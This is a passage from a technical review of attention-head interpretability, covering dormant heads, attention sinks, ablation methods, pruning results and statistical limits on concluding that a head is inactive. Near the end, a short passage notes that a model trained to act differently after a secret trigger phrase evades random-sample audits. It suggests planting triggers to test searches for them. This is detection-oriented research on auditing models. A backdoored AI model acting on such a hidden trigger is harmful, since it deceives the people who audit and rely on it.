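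Output gates also change what an analyst has to record. The gate multiplies every write coefficient, so a head can attend sharply to a meaningful word and still write almost nothing. Its attention pattern would give no sign that it was dormant. With a separate gate for each entry of the head's output, the labels themselves become less reliable. These gates act between the two halves of the value-output matrix, W_V and W_O:

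```
y_i = sum over j ≤ i of  A_ij x_j W_V diag(g_i) W_O
```

The head now maps what it reads to what it writes through the matrix W_V diag(g_i) W_O, which changes from token to token. The matrix's singular directions can change too, so directions taken from W_VO describe the head only when all its gates are fully open.

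## Measuring whether a head is inactive in a forward pass

A head's output depends on more than its attention pattern, but researchers have often counted inactive heads by counting attention sinks, reasoning that a head attending to BOS writes almost nothing. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared this method with several others, then removed the heads each method picked out and checked whether the model still worked. They used 14 open models: four Llama 3 models, four versions of OLMo-2-7B and six Qwen2.5 models.

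### Six measures and twelve scores

Each measure gives a head one number for a given text, and a threshold τ turns that number into a verdict. The head counts as potentially inactive if

```
first-token attention:     (1/n) × sum over i of A_i1       >  τ
attention entropy:         (1/n) × sum over i of Ent(A_i)   <  τ
first-token value norm:    ||v_1||                          <  τ
average value norm:        (1/n) × sum over j of ||v_j||    <  τ
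last-token output norm:    ||z_n||                          <  τ
average output norm:       (1/n) × sum over i of ||z_i||    <  τ

where   Ent(A_i) = − sum over j ≤ i of  A_ij log A_ij
and     z_i      =   sum over j ≤ i of  A_ij v_j
```

The text has n tokens, v_j is the value vector of token j, and the norm of a vector is its length. The vector z_i is the head's output before the output half of W_VO maps it into the residual stream.

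Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is 0 when all the attention falls on one token and about 2.1 when eight tokens share it equally. Low entropy can indicate a sink anywhere in the text, but a head that attends sharply to one useful word also has low entropy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose not to treat high entropy as a sign of inactivity, because heads in early layers tend to spread their attention widely and early layers tend to be important.

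Typical vector lengths differ a lot between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Each measure therefore has a second version that divides a head's score by the average score in its layer, giving 12 scores in total. If the four heads of a layer have average output norms of 0.2, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, the layer's average is 1.0 and the first head's normalised score is 0.2.

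The scores pick out quite different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. First-token attention flagged fewer than 19% of the heads that any of the other scores flagged.

### Zeroing the flagged heads

To find out which heads a model can do without, the experiment runs each model on the MMLU test set, which has 14,042 questions with four options each. For every question, the program scores the heads and sets the outputs of the flagged ones to zero, and the model then answers. Each question starts with all heads intact, so the removed heads can differ between questions. The seven thresholds for each score are chosen from the distribution of scores on MMLU and remove up to about 30% of the heads.

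The result for each score is the largest share of heads, averaged over questions, that the program can zero while accuracy stays within 1% of the intact model's. With first-token attention, the average over the 14 models was 4.61%. With the best of the other 11 scores for each model, it was 12.18%. Averaging the published figures by family shows where the gap comes from:

| Family | Models | First-token attention | Best other score |
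|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4 | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All | 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, 19.54% of heads could be removed when chosen by the best score, but only 1.46% when chosen by first-token attention. First-token attention allowed slightly more heads to be removed in three models: Llama-3.2-3B (8.34% against 8.05%), Qwen2.5-1.5B (7.55% against 7.49%) and Qwen2.5-14B (11.04% against 9.88%).

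Comparing one score with the best of 11 gives the 11 an advantage. But one of them, the layer-normalised average output norm, was the best for eight of the 14 models and among the top three for 13, so picking the best score for each model can't explain most of the gap. The pattern also held on two other benchmarks. The averages were 21.38% and 10.01% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 14.45% and 6.90% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

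When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the output after the output projection, as in the write coefficient, the average share on three models fell only from 8.60% to 8.29%.

The figures for individual models are less reliable than the overall comparison. The share for OLMo-2-7B rises from 8.34% to 18.95% after its first round of fine-tuning, while the share for Llama-3.1-8B falls from 17.11% to 10.97% in its instruction-tuned version. Yet the same study found that fine-tuning barely changes the distributions of head scores. Each share depends on where an accuracy curve crosses the 1% line, and a small change in the curve can move that crossing point a long way.

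A head can also be removable when its output is well above zero. Flagging 15% of the heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo model on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457 on the normalised output norm, so some of the flagged heads may write almost half as much as the average head in their layer. They count as inactive because the model answers about as well without them.

### How attention weights mislead

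Measuring attention to the first token misses many inactive heads because the first token isn't always the sink. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2-7B uses two sinks, one of them later in the text. A head can also write very little without any sink, if all the tokens it attends to have small value vectors.

Text length also affects how much attention heads give the first token. MMLU prompts with five worked examples run to about 3,000 tokens, so a head has many more tokens to attend to. Some heads in Qwen2.5-7B give the first token over 80% of their attention on web pages of varying length, but essentially none do on MMLU. For the instruction-tuned OLMo model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the first-token threshold to 0.077 to flag 15% of the heads on MMLU. That threshold flags heads that give the first token less than a tenth of their attention, which is too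 little to call the token an attention sink.

Attention weights can also make a working head look inactive. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) tested models that process several kinds of media by removing heads one at a time. Removing some heads raised performance and removing others lowered it, and both groups included heads with similarly high sink scores.

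Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* how two mechanisms, which they call adaptive NOP and broadcast, can produce the same attention pattern. In an adaptive NOP (named after the "no operation" instruction in computing), the sink has a tiny value vector, so the head writes almost nothing. In broadcast, the sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds much the same vector at many positions.

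They prove a bound that separates the two. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V_max. Then the sink's value vector v_s satisfies

```
||v_s|| ≤ (δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)
```

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its output is no longer than 0.1, and no value vector is longer than 2, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.21. The other tokens get too little attention to cancel a large value at the sink, so a head this concentrated on a sink with a large value must be writing something.

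Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. One group, mostly in early to middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and the heads' outputs at different positions were close to multiples of a single vector.

Zeroing the value of a NOP-like sink barely affected the model's final image representations, but giving it the value of an ordinary token disrupted them. Removing the contribution of a broadcast-like sink did have an effect. An analyst could not have told from attention maps alone which heads the model could do without. These results come from vision transformers, where a sink can take in information from the whole image, so they don't show how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

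### Heads that count with a sink

A language model can also use a sink as part of a calculation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input tokens don't come with character counts. Several heads in the first layer do most of the early counting, and each uses the previous newline as a sink.

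Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified version with one head. At the start of a line, the head gives all its attention to the newline, whose value is zero. Every later token in the line takes a fixed share α of the attention away from it. Each of these tokens writes along the same direction d, by an amount proportional to its length in characters. After m tokens with lengths L_1 to L_m, the head has

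```
attention to the newline  =  1 − α m
output                    =  α × (L_1 + L_2 + ... + L_m) × d
```

With α = 0.05 and six tokens of 3, 5, 4, 6, 2 and 4 characters, the newline still receives 70% of the attention, but the output is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 units of d, exactly proportional to the number of characters. The count comes from the 30% of attention that is not on the sink. With this α, attention on the newline falls to zero after 20 tokens, so a longer line would need other heads that start counting later.

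The real heads do have different starting points. One of them attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. The newline's value isn't zero, so while the head attends to it, the head writes towards counts of 5 to 20 characters and away from counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, it writes towards a count of about 40, adjusted for whether the tokens it attends to are shorter or longer than average. In between, it mixes the two outputs.

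No single head gives an accurate count over the whole line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

Some causal evidence supports this account. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in some code files, heads that normally attend to the previous newline partly attended to "@@" instead, and the model no longer predicted the line break. Across the 180 two-character insertions they tested, those that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

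Counting heads are a problem both for rules that treat attention to a newline or BOS as a sign of inactivity and for measures of output size. In the simplified version, the output just after a newline is close to zero because the line has barely begun, so even a very small write is informative. Setting the head's output to zero throughout the text would give the layers that use this count a start-of-line count at every position.

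### Pruning the heads that attend to BOS

Discarding heads by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' best score can't make a model faster, because the program has to compute a head's output before it can score the head. Pruning instead removes the same heads for every input. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, used attention to BOS to choose which heads to prune in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

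They measured each head's average attention to BOS on MMLU questions and permanently zeroed the output weights of the heads with the highest averages. They did not prune the first and last layers. The table gives results at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, with the intact model's score before each arrow. The multiple-choice column averages eight benchmarks. GSM8K consists of multi-step school maths problems, and HumanEval asks for short programs.

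| Model | Multiple choice | Perplexity | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% | 34.8% → 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1% → 44.5% | 36.6% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% | 75.0% → 54.3% |

Gemma-3-12B lost less accuracy on GSM8K, falling from 71.5% to 66.7%. At a ratio of 25%, its multiple-choice average fell from 71.6% to 69.4%. At the same ratio, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell to 63.1% and its perplexity rose to 20.6.

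On multiple-choice questions, BOS attention is a useful guide to which heads can be removed from a model. Sok and colleagues compared it with two pruning methods, one based on the size of the weights and the other on the weights and activations together. Pruning by BOS attention gave the best multiple-choice average in all four models. With 12.5% of its heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.4%. This is roughly in line with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding that they could safely remove 8.56% of the model's heads using first-token attention.

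Sok and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, and removing those with high BOS scores had almost no effect on MMLU. This is weaker evidence than the pruning results, because Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and losing any one of them seldom matters much. Sok and colleagues conclude that heads with strong BOS sinks are largely redundant, especially in deeper layers. That is hard to accept for Qwen3-4B, which lost nearly two thirds of its GSM8K score.

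### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

Some of these losses may come from the way the heads were removed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference texts, μ, and the part that varies with the text, δ:

```
intact head:      y_i = μ_i + δ_i
zero-ablation:    y_i = 0            (removes both parts)
mean-ablation:    y_i = μ_i          (removes only δ_i)
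```

A head pinned to BOS writes a nearly constant vector, so its δ is close to zero, but its μ may not be. Later layers were trained with that constant present, much as they were with the model's bias terms, so removing it by zero-ablation can hurt the model's performance even though the head carries no information about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this objection to zero-ablation to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, with the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream.

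That study mean-ablated the first-layer heads of a small transformer trained to continue number sequences. The squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, still very low, which suggests that little of what those heads wrote depended on the input.

Sok and colleagues used zero-ablation without correcting for the lost average output. They mention FLAP, an existing pruning method that adds the average back. Doing the same might have removed some of the rise in perplexity, but we can't tell how much from their results. The 12.18% found by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues has the same limitation, because it includes only heads whose constant output is also dispensable. Scores based on small outputs would rarely flag a head that writes a large constant. A count based on mean-ablation would probably be higher.

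The choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Zero-ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and mean-ablation by 36.3, with standard deviations of about 6 points across random samples of the questions. Most of what these heads contributed must have varied with the input.

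In other cases the difference is larger. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the parts needed for one task. Zero-ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance. The study attributes this to the unusual states that zeroing can cause in later components.

In mean-ablation, a head's average output depends on the reference texts, so a head that is active only in some domains will have a different average in each. The average may also be misleading. For a counting head, it would correspond to a typical position in the line, and the ablated head would write that same position at the start and end of every line. In preliminary experiments, *Thinking Sparks!* found that practical versions of mean-ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and the study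 relied on zero-ablation instead.

Zero-ablation tests whether the model's output depends on anything the head writes, including its constant part, while mean-ablation tests whether it depends on what the head has read from this particular text. If mean-ablating a head has little effect but zero-ablating it changes the output noticeably, the head is better described as a bias term than as inactive.

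Both methods also affect later heads' attention. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) separates out this effect by freezing attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did, so that later heads attend as they would in the intact model. Any remaining effect comes from removing what the head supplies to later value vectors and to the output. A head that mainly helps later heads find the right token could therefore look dispensable when attention patterns are frozen but important when they aren't.

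### What a multiple-choice score can miss

A multiple-choice test counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Suppose removing some heads lowers the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises each of the other three to 0.2. Accuracy doesn't change, although the model is much less certain. Perplexity would reflect the difference, which may be why it rose in all of Sok and colleagues' models while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

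But perplexity on a single collection of text isn't a reliable substitute. At a pruning ratio of 25%, the method that uses weights and activations left Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 10.8, about half that of BOS pruning, yet its multiple-choice average was almost six points lower.

A multiple-choice answer also takes only one forward pass. When a model writes out a solution, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this and that wrongly zeroing a single head could ruin the rest of a generated text. The Qwen3-4B results suggest the concern is justified. Removing random heads provides weaker evidence for it. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroing five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered MMLU by 0.2 points and GSM8K by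 6.0, but the GSM8K figure varied by almost as much between runs.

Other abilities may not appear in the test at all. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that carry the character count from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a newline. MMLU has no questions about line breaks, so a benchmark run could classify the counting heads as inactive even though they are useful on other text.

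*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) trains an on-off switch for every head, penalising both the number of heads left on and any increase in the model's prediction loss on a task. The heads that end up switched off are redundant by that standard, but removing them suppresses the model's verbatim recall of memorised text. A test of the original task could easily miss this effect.

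## Heads that are active only on some inputs

A head that is inactive on a benchmark's questions may still be needed for other kinds of text. Guo and colleagues looked for heads that are dormant on one kind of text and active on another. Their clearest example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B (they count both from zero), the head mentioned at the start.

### Code and prose in Llama 2-7B

Guo and colleagues plotted the head's attention weights on three random samples from the Wikipedia part of RedPajama and three from the GitHub part. RedPajama is an open reconstruction of the data used to train the first Llama models. The head attended to sink tokens in the Wikipedia samples and to other tokens in the GitHub code.

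They then set the head's value vectors to zero and measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss changed on sequences from both sources. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss rose significantly on code and hardly changed on prose. The paper plots these changes but doesn't give the numbers.

Together, the attention maps and the loss changes support the conclusion that the head writes little on prose, which neither would show alone. Zeroing the value vectors also removes any constant the head writes from the sink, so the Wikipedia result suggests that the model does not need that constant on prose.

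The paper's appendix describes two more heads from the same layer. Head 28 is more dormant on code and more active on prose, the opposite of head 25. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, with no visible difference between Wikipedia and GitHub. Guo and colleagues say that many heads depend on context in this way and that they featured head 25 because its condition is easy to interpret. Three heads from one layer can't show how common such heads are. Still, an engineer who used only Wikipedia to choose which heads to prune might remove head 25, and one who used only GitHub might remove head 28.

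"Code" may also be too broad a description of what activates head 25. GitHub files differ from encyclopedia articles in their indentation, punctuation and repeated names, and the experiment compares whole sources. The head might respond to a pattern that is common in code and rare in prose. If a share q of the tokens are triggers, and zeroing the head raises the loss by g at each of them, then

```
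change in average loss = q × g
```

Suppose g is 0.5, and triggers make up 10% of the tokens in code and 0.1% in prose. The average loss would rise by 0.05 on code but only 0.0005 on prose, although the head would matter equally at each trigger in both. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when the effect at a few tokens is large.

The training data may also influence which tokens a dormant head can attend to. Guo and colleagues observed that dormant heads in Llama 2 tend to have two sinks on prose, BOS and the first delimiter (such as a full stop), while those in Llama 3.1 8B have only BOS. They suggest this is because delimiters carry more meaning in code, which made up at most 8% of Llama 2's training data and about 17% of Llama 3.1's. Their explanation is a guess based on a handful of models that also differ in other ways.

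### Dormant and necessary within one prompt

In Guo and colleagues' toy task, the head switched between dormant and active from one character to the next. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found heads in full-sized language models that seem to do the same. They gave models a list of sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and asked for 3+3. A model that has picked up the pattern answers 7.

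To find the heads responsible in Gemma-2 9B, they ran the model on this prompt and on a matching prompt with correct sums. They copied parts of the second run into the first and measured how far the answer moved from 7 back towards 6. Three groups of heads stood out:

- **Previous-token heads** act at the answer to each example. They attend to the "=" just before it, and Ye and colleagues think they register that the answer differs from the one the model expected.
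- **Function-induction heads** act at the final "=". They attend to the answers of the earlier examples and write the "+1".
- **Consolidation heads**, in the last two layers, seem to combine this information into the final answer.

The function-induction heads are necessary for the task. With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these heads with their outputs from the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference. Zero-ablating or mean-ablating the function-induction heads had the same effect as replacing their outputs.

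Many of the heads involved in the task also attend to BOS, mostly at positions that have no causal role in it. A function-induction head can therefore attend to BOS at a plus sign and, a few tokens later, supply information the model needs in order to answer.

Ye and colleagues infer from attention alone that the heads are inactive at those other positions, following the common view that a head attending to BOS does almost nothing. They didn't report how much the heads write at those positions. The consolidation heads are a reason to be cautious about this inference, because they attend mainly to BOS and the current token at every position, including the one where the model answers.

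Averaging over positions can hide this switching. In an invented version of the prompt, there are 16 examples of six tokens each, four tokens for the last question, and BOS, which makes 101 tokens. Suppose a head gives BOS 10% of its attention at the 17 equals signs and 95% everywhere else. Its average attention to BOS is

```
(17 × 0.10 + 84 × 0.95) / 101 ≈ 0.81
```

Classifying a head as inactive when this average exceeds 80% would discard a head that the answer depends on. Recording the attention weights separately for each position would avoid this mistake.

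These heads also write different outputs on different prompts. Ye and colleagues took each head's output at the final "=", added it to the model's state on a simple copying prompt, and recorded how the scores of the ten digits changed. For an input digit x, one head mainly raised the score of x + 1, while another raised the scores of all digits above x. The combined output of nine heads produced the full "+1". When the examples in the prompt were off by two instead of one, the heads' outputs changed to match, so a label such as "adds one" would be correct only for some prompts.

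### Labels taken from a set of images

Live analysis can see such changes only if the test inputs include them. This limit is easiest to see in TextSpan, a method for labelling the heads of CLIP's vision transformer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, introduced it. It needs a large set of images, such as the photographs in ImageNet, and a pool of text descriptions that broadly cover what images can show. For each head, it works as follows:

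1. Run the model on all the images and record what the head adds to the class token each time, mapped into the space that images and captions share.
2. Find the text description along which these outputs vary most from image to image, and add it to the head's list.
3. Remove that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, then return to step 2.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) points out that removing each direction makes the next description account for variation that the earlier ones left unexplained. The result is a ranked list of descriptions, which still needs a label for what they have in common. The study had ChatGPT supply this label after showing it five heads that the researchers had labelled by hand.

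Some lists are easy to name. One head's list includes "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", so the head seems to respond to the number of people or things. Another list is harder to name because it includes "A photo with the letter K", "Urban nostalgia" and "Serendipitous discovery".

Gentile and colleagues object that such labels inherit the biases of the images. They also find the labels coarse, because each one describes a whole head, while SITH labels every read and write direction separately.

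The bias can take two forms. One is omission. If a head writes an amount w of some concept on a share q of the images and none on the rest, the variance of that write is

```
variance = w² × q × (1 − q)
```

Suppose a head writes 10 units of "X-ray" on 25 of 50,000 images, and 1 unit of "outdoors" on half of them. The variance is about 0.05 for "X-ray" and 0.25 for "outdoors", so TextSpan would list "outdoors" first, even though the head writes ten times as much on an X-ray image. If the dataset had no X-rays, the variance for "X-ray" would be zero and TextSpan would not list it. A constant write also has no variance, so TextSpan would leave out whatever a head adds to every image.

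The other form is confusion between things that appear together. If nearly every photo of a surfboard in the dataset also shows the sea, the head's outputs vary with both, and it is hard to tell from the images which one the head responds to.

SITH avoids both problems at the labelling stage because it doesn't use the head's outputs, but it also loses the information in them. TextSpan's label for a head at least describes something that the head wrote on real photographs. If no dataset elicits what a SITH label describes, the label has not been shown to matter, since the model may never produce the input that the read direction requires. Gentile and colleagues used real images from Conceptual 12M to check whether their labels matched anything visual.

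How much the bias matters depends on what the labels are used for. It did little harm in a test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on backgrounds that don't match their natural habitat, which misleads models that rely on the background. Gentile and colleagues report that removing the heads TextSpan had linked to backgrounds raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.8%, so the labels carried over well enough to these unusual images. The labels would be much weaker evidence that a head never writes a certain concept, because CLIP trained on a far larger and more varied collection than ImageNet.

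### What a silent sample rules out

Statistics can put a limit on what such a negative result shows. Suppose a head activates in a fraction p of all sequences from some source, where "activates" means that its output exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. The probability of seeing no activation in n independent random sequences is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

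```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. If the head never activates in 1,000 sequences, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In a service that handles a million similar sequences a day, the head could activate on up to 3,000 of them.

| Sequences without an activation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 100 | 3% |
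| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 14,042 (the MMLU test set) | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The first row covers the three Wikipedia samples in Guo and colleagues' attention maps. It uses the exact formula because the approximation fails for very small samples. Those three samples alone would rule out only that a head is active on more than 63% of Wikipedia texts, so the loss measurements matter.

The bound also applies only to a single head chosen in advance. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and an analyst who lists all the silent ones has many chances to be wrong. A simple correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/1,024 to give a bound that holds for all the heads at once with 95% confidence. The 3 then becomes 9.9, so 1,000 silent sequences only show that each head's rate is below about 1%. If the analyst tests 128 write directions in every head, the 3 becomes 14.8.

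It is tempting to count tokens instead of sequences. A thousand sequences of 2,000 tokens contain two million tokens, and 3 divided by two million is a very small number. But tokens from the same sequence share a topic, a language and a format. If a head activates only on code and the sample contains no code, another thousand tokens from each article would add almost nothing. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this, in which N is the total number of tokens, m is the number per sequence and ρ measures how alike tokens in the same sequence are:

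```
effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

The two million tokens are equivalent to about 10,000 independent tokens if ρ = 0.1, and to only 1,000, the number of sequences, if ρ = 1. If a head never activates in the sample, we cannot estimate ρ for its activations, so the number of sequences is the safer count. Even that can be too high if the sample contains near-copies of the same document or many files from the same software project.

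No correction can extend the bound to a different source. Testing head 25 on a million Wikipedia articles could establish that it is almost always dormant on Wikipedia, but not how often it is active on GitHub.

### Searching for rarely triggered behaviour

Behaviour that a model shows only on rare inputs is hard to find by recording activations. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million sequences, a researcher needs about three million random sequences. Recording every head at every position on that much text takes a lot of compute and storage, and a trigger could easily be rarer than that.

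Off-by-one addition is a harmless example. Ye and colleagues think such sums are absent or very rare in training data, so a random sample of web pages would probably never show the heads responsible adding one to a sum. A search for heads that are inactive on ordinary text might miss them too, because most of them also write something during ordinary addition. Ye and colleagues found that the same heads contribute to a letter-shifting cipher, base-8 addition, and multiple-choice questions where the examples shift every answer by one letter. Heads that are often active can still produce rare behaviour, so a search has to examine what heads write as well as whether they write.

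The problem is worse if someone has trained a model to behave differently after a secret phrase. The 3/n bound would then describe how rarely the phrase occurs in the sampled text. Anyone who knows the phrase can type it at any time, so its rarity gives no protection.

Choosing inputs deliberately is often more efficient than enlarging a random sample. Suppose 1% of a collection is code, and a head activates in 1% of the code files. A researcher would need about 30,000 random documents for a 95% chance of seeing it activate, but only about 300 if all of them were code. Sampling each language, format and subject separately can give a similar gain even when the researcher doesn't know what activates the head. Recording each head's largest output and its position, as well as its average output, would also make a brief activation easier to detect when the head is inactive on thousands of other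 tokens.

A researcher can use the weights to choose further inputs to try. If a write direction has a worrying label, the researcher can look for texts that match its read direction and, if the head still attends to a sink, vary the surrounding text. One clear activation shows that the concept isn't always dormant. If the search finds nothing, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the researcher didn't choose the inputs at random. The strength of this negative result depends on how well the search finds triggers that are known to exist, which the researcher can test by planting some.

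## Testing weight-based labels against live behaviour

If a head's weights link England to London, the head should promote "London" when the model reads a sentence about England. Elhelo and Geva checked this for the relations they had scored from the weights. They then removed the highest-scoring heads to see whether the model could still answer questions about those relations.

### Comparing static scores with live ones

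They put each source word into four short templates, including "This is a document about England" and "The story of England contains". For every head, they recorded the output at the source word, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix U, and checked whether the target was among the top k tokens:

```
phi*_R(h) = (pairs (s, t) in R with t among the top k scores in y_s U)
            / (all pairs in R)
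```

Here y_s is what head h writes at the source word s. The live score phi* is computed like the static score phi, with the same k, but uses a recorded output instead of the row of M. Elhelo and Geva avoided prompts containing only the source word because attention sinks could have biased the result.

They computed the live score once with normal attention and once with the source word attending only to itself. The second version removes the routing step, so the head's output is x_s W_VO, plus a constant from the value bias in models that have one. It therefore tests only whether the word's vector in that layer still resembles the embedding used to compute the static score.

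The table shows the correlation between the static and live scores across the heads of Llama 3.1 8B for eight of the 19 relations tested.

| Relation | Forced attention | Normal attention | Highest static score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
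| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Word to compound ("hot" to "hotdog") | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Work to location ("chef" to "kitchen") | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

With forced attention, the correlation between static and live scores is at least 0.67 for 17 of the 19 relations. No head has a static score above 0.18 for either of the other two, so there was little to confirm. The high correlations are good evidence that W_VO keeps its meaning in deeper layers, where many heads and MLPs have already added to the word's vector.

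The labels also applied to words that the static scores did not cover. In GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, Elhelo and Geva repeated the test with source words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it was lower by up to 0.13.

Normal attention lowers the correlation for some relations, most sharply for last letters. Elhelo and Geva suggest that a head may switch to another operation depending on the context. The drops are often larger in other models. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying falls from 0.88 to 0.45, while the correlation for capitals falls only from 0.95 to 0.91.

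The difference between the two columns only partly measures the effect of routing. Correlation ignores scale, so the two columns would be identical if normal attention halved every head's live score. The equal figures for capitals therefore don't show that heads promote capitals as often when they can attend elsewhere.

The test also records what a head writes only at "England", but in a prompt such as "The capital of England is", the model predicts the answer at "is". A head could attend to "England" from one of these positions and to the first token from the other.

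### An almost silent head can pass

Like the static score, the live score depends only on ranks, so it does not measure the size of the output. Suppose that a head attending fully to "England" adds 4 to the score of "London", 3 to the score of "Paris" and nothing to most other words. If it instead gives "England" only 5% of its attention and the rest to a sink with a value of zero, it adds 0.2 to "London" and 0.15 to "Paris". "London" still ranks first, so the head passes the test in both cases.

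Ignoring the final normalisation, adding 4 to the score of "London" makes it about 55 times as likely relative to a word whose score doesn't change, while adding 0.2 makes it only about 1.2 times as likely. A head can therefore have a high live score even when it is dormant on the prompt.

A sink's value is rarely exactly zero, and in some models the recorded output also includes the value bias, which the static score leaves out. If these constants add more than 0.2 to the scores of enough other words, "London" drops out of the top k and the head fails. The live score depends on how the source word's contribution compares with everything else the head writes, but not on whether the total is large enough to matter. Recording the length of each output vector, as some measures of inactivity do, would have separated heads that write "London" strongly from those that barely write it.

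### Most heads score zero

A correlation of 0.85 can also suggest more agreement than there is, because very few heads have anything to do with capitals. In the ablation experiment, Elhelo and Geva removed heads for each relation in order of static score until no head with a score above zero remained, they had removed 150 heads (250 for Llama 3.1 70B), or accuracy fell to zero. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, they stopped after 19 heads with accuracy still at 0.22, so the other 1,005 heads must have a static score of exactly zero.

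The published significance levels match a correlation over all 1,024 heads and all four templates, so it apparently includes these zeros. Elhelo and Geva don't give a correlation without them, but we can work out how much they could contribute. Suppose that the 1,005 heads also score zero live, and that among the other 19 the static and live scores are completely unrelated. If c is the standard deviation of the 19 scores divided by their mean (taken to be the same for both measures), and f is 19/1,024, the correlation over all heads is

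```
r = (1 − f) / (1 − f + c²)
```

For c = 0.5, this gives a correlation of 0.80, even though the static score would be useless for ranking the 19 heads. For c = 1, it gives 0.50. c is probably closer to 1, because only five of the 19 heads reach a static score of 0.15 and the highest is 0.49. If so, a correlation of 0.85 requires the two measures to agree to some extent within the 19 heads as well, though one or two heads that score high on both could account for much of that agreement.

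Static scores of zero are correct predictions if the live scores are also zero, but they are easy ones, because a head with no connection to capitals will hardly ever place the right city among the top 25 of 130,000 tokens. The correlation therefore mainly supports using the weights to find the few relevant heads. It is weaker evidence that a head with a static score of 0.4 will have a higher live score than one with 0.2.

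### Removing the labelled heads

Ablating a group of heads tests whether their combined output is large enough to matter, because removing outputs that are all tiny should have little effect. In Pythia 12B, removing the capital heads reduced accuracy on capitals to zero, as described at the start. Elhelo and Geva zeroed the outputs only at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The heads attended as they normally would, so this tests routing and content together.

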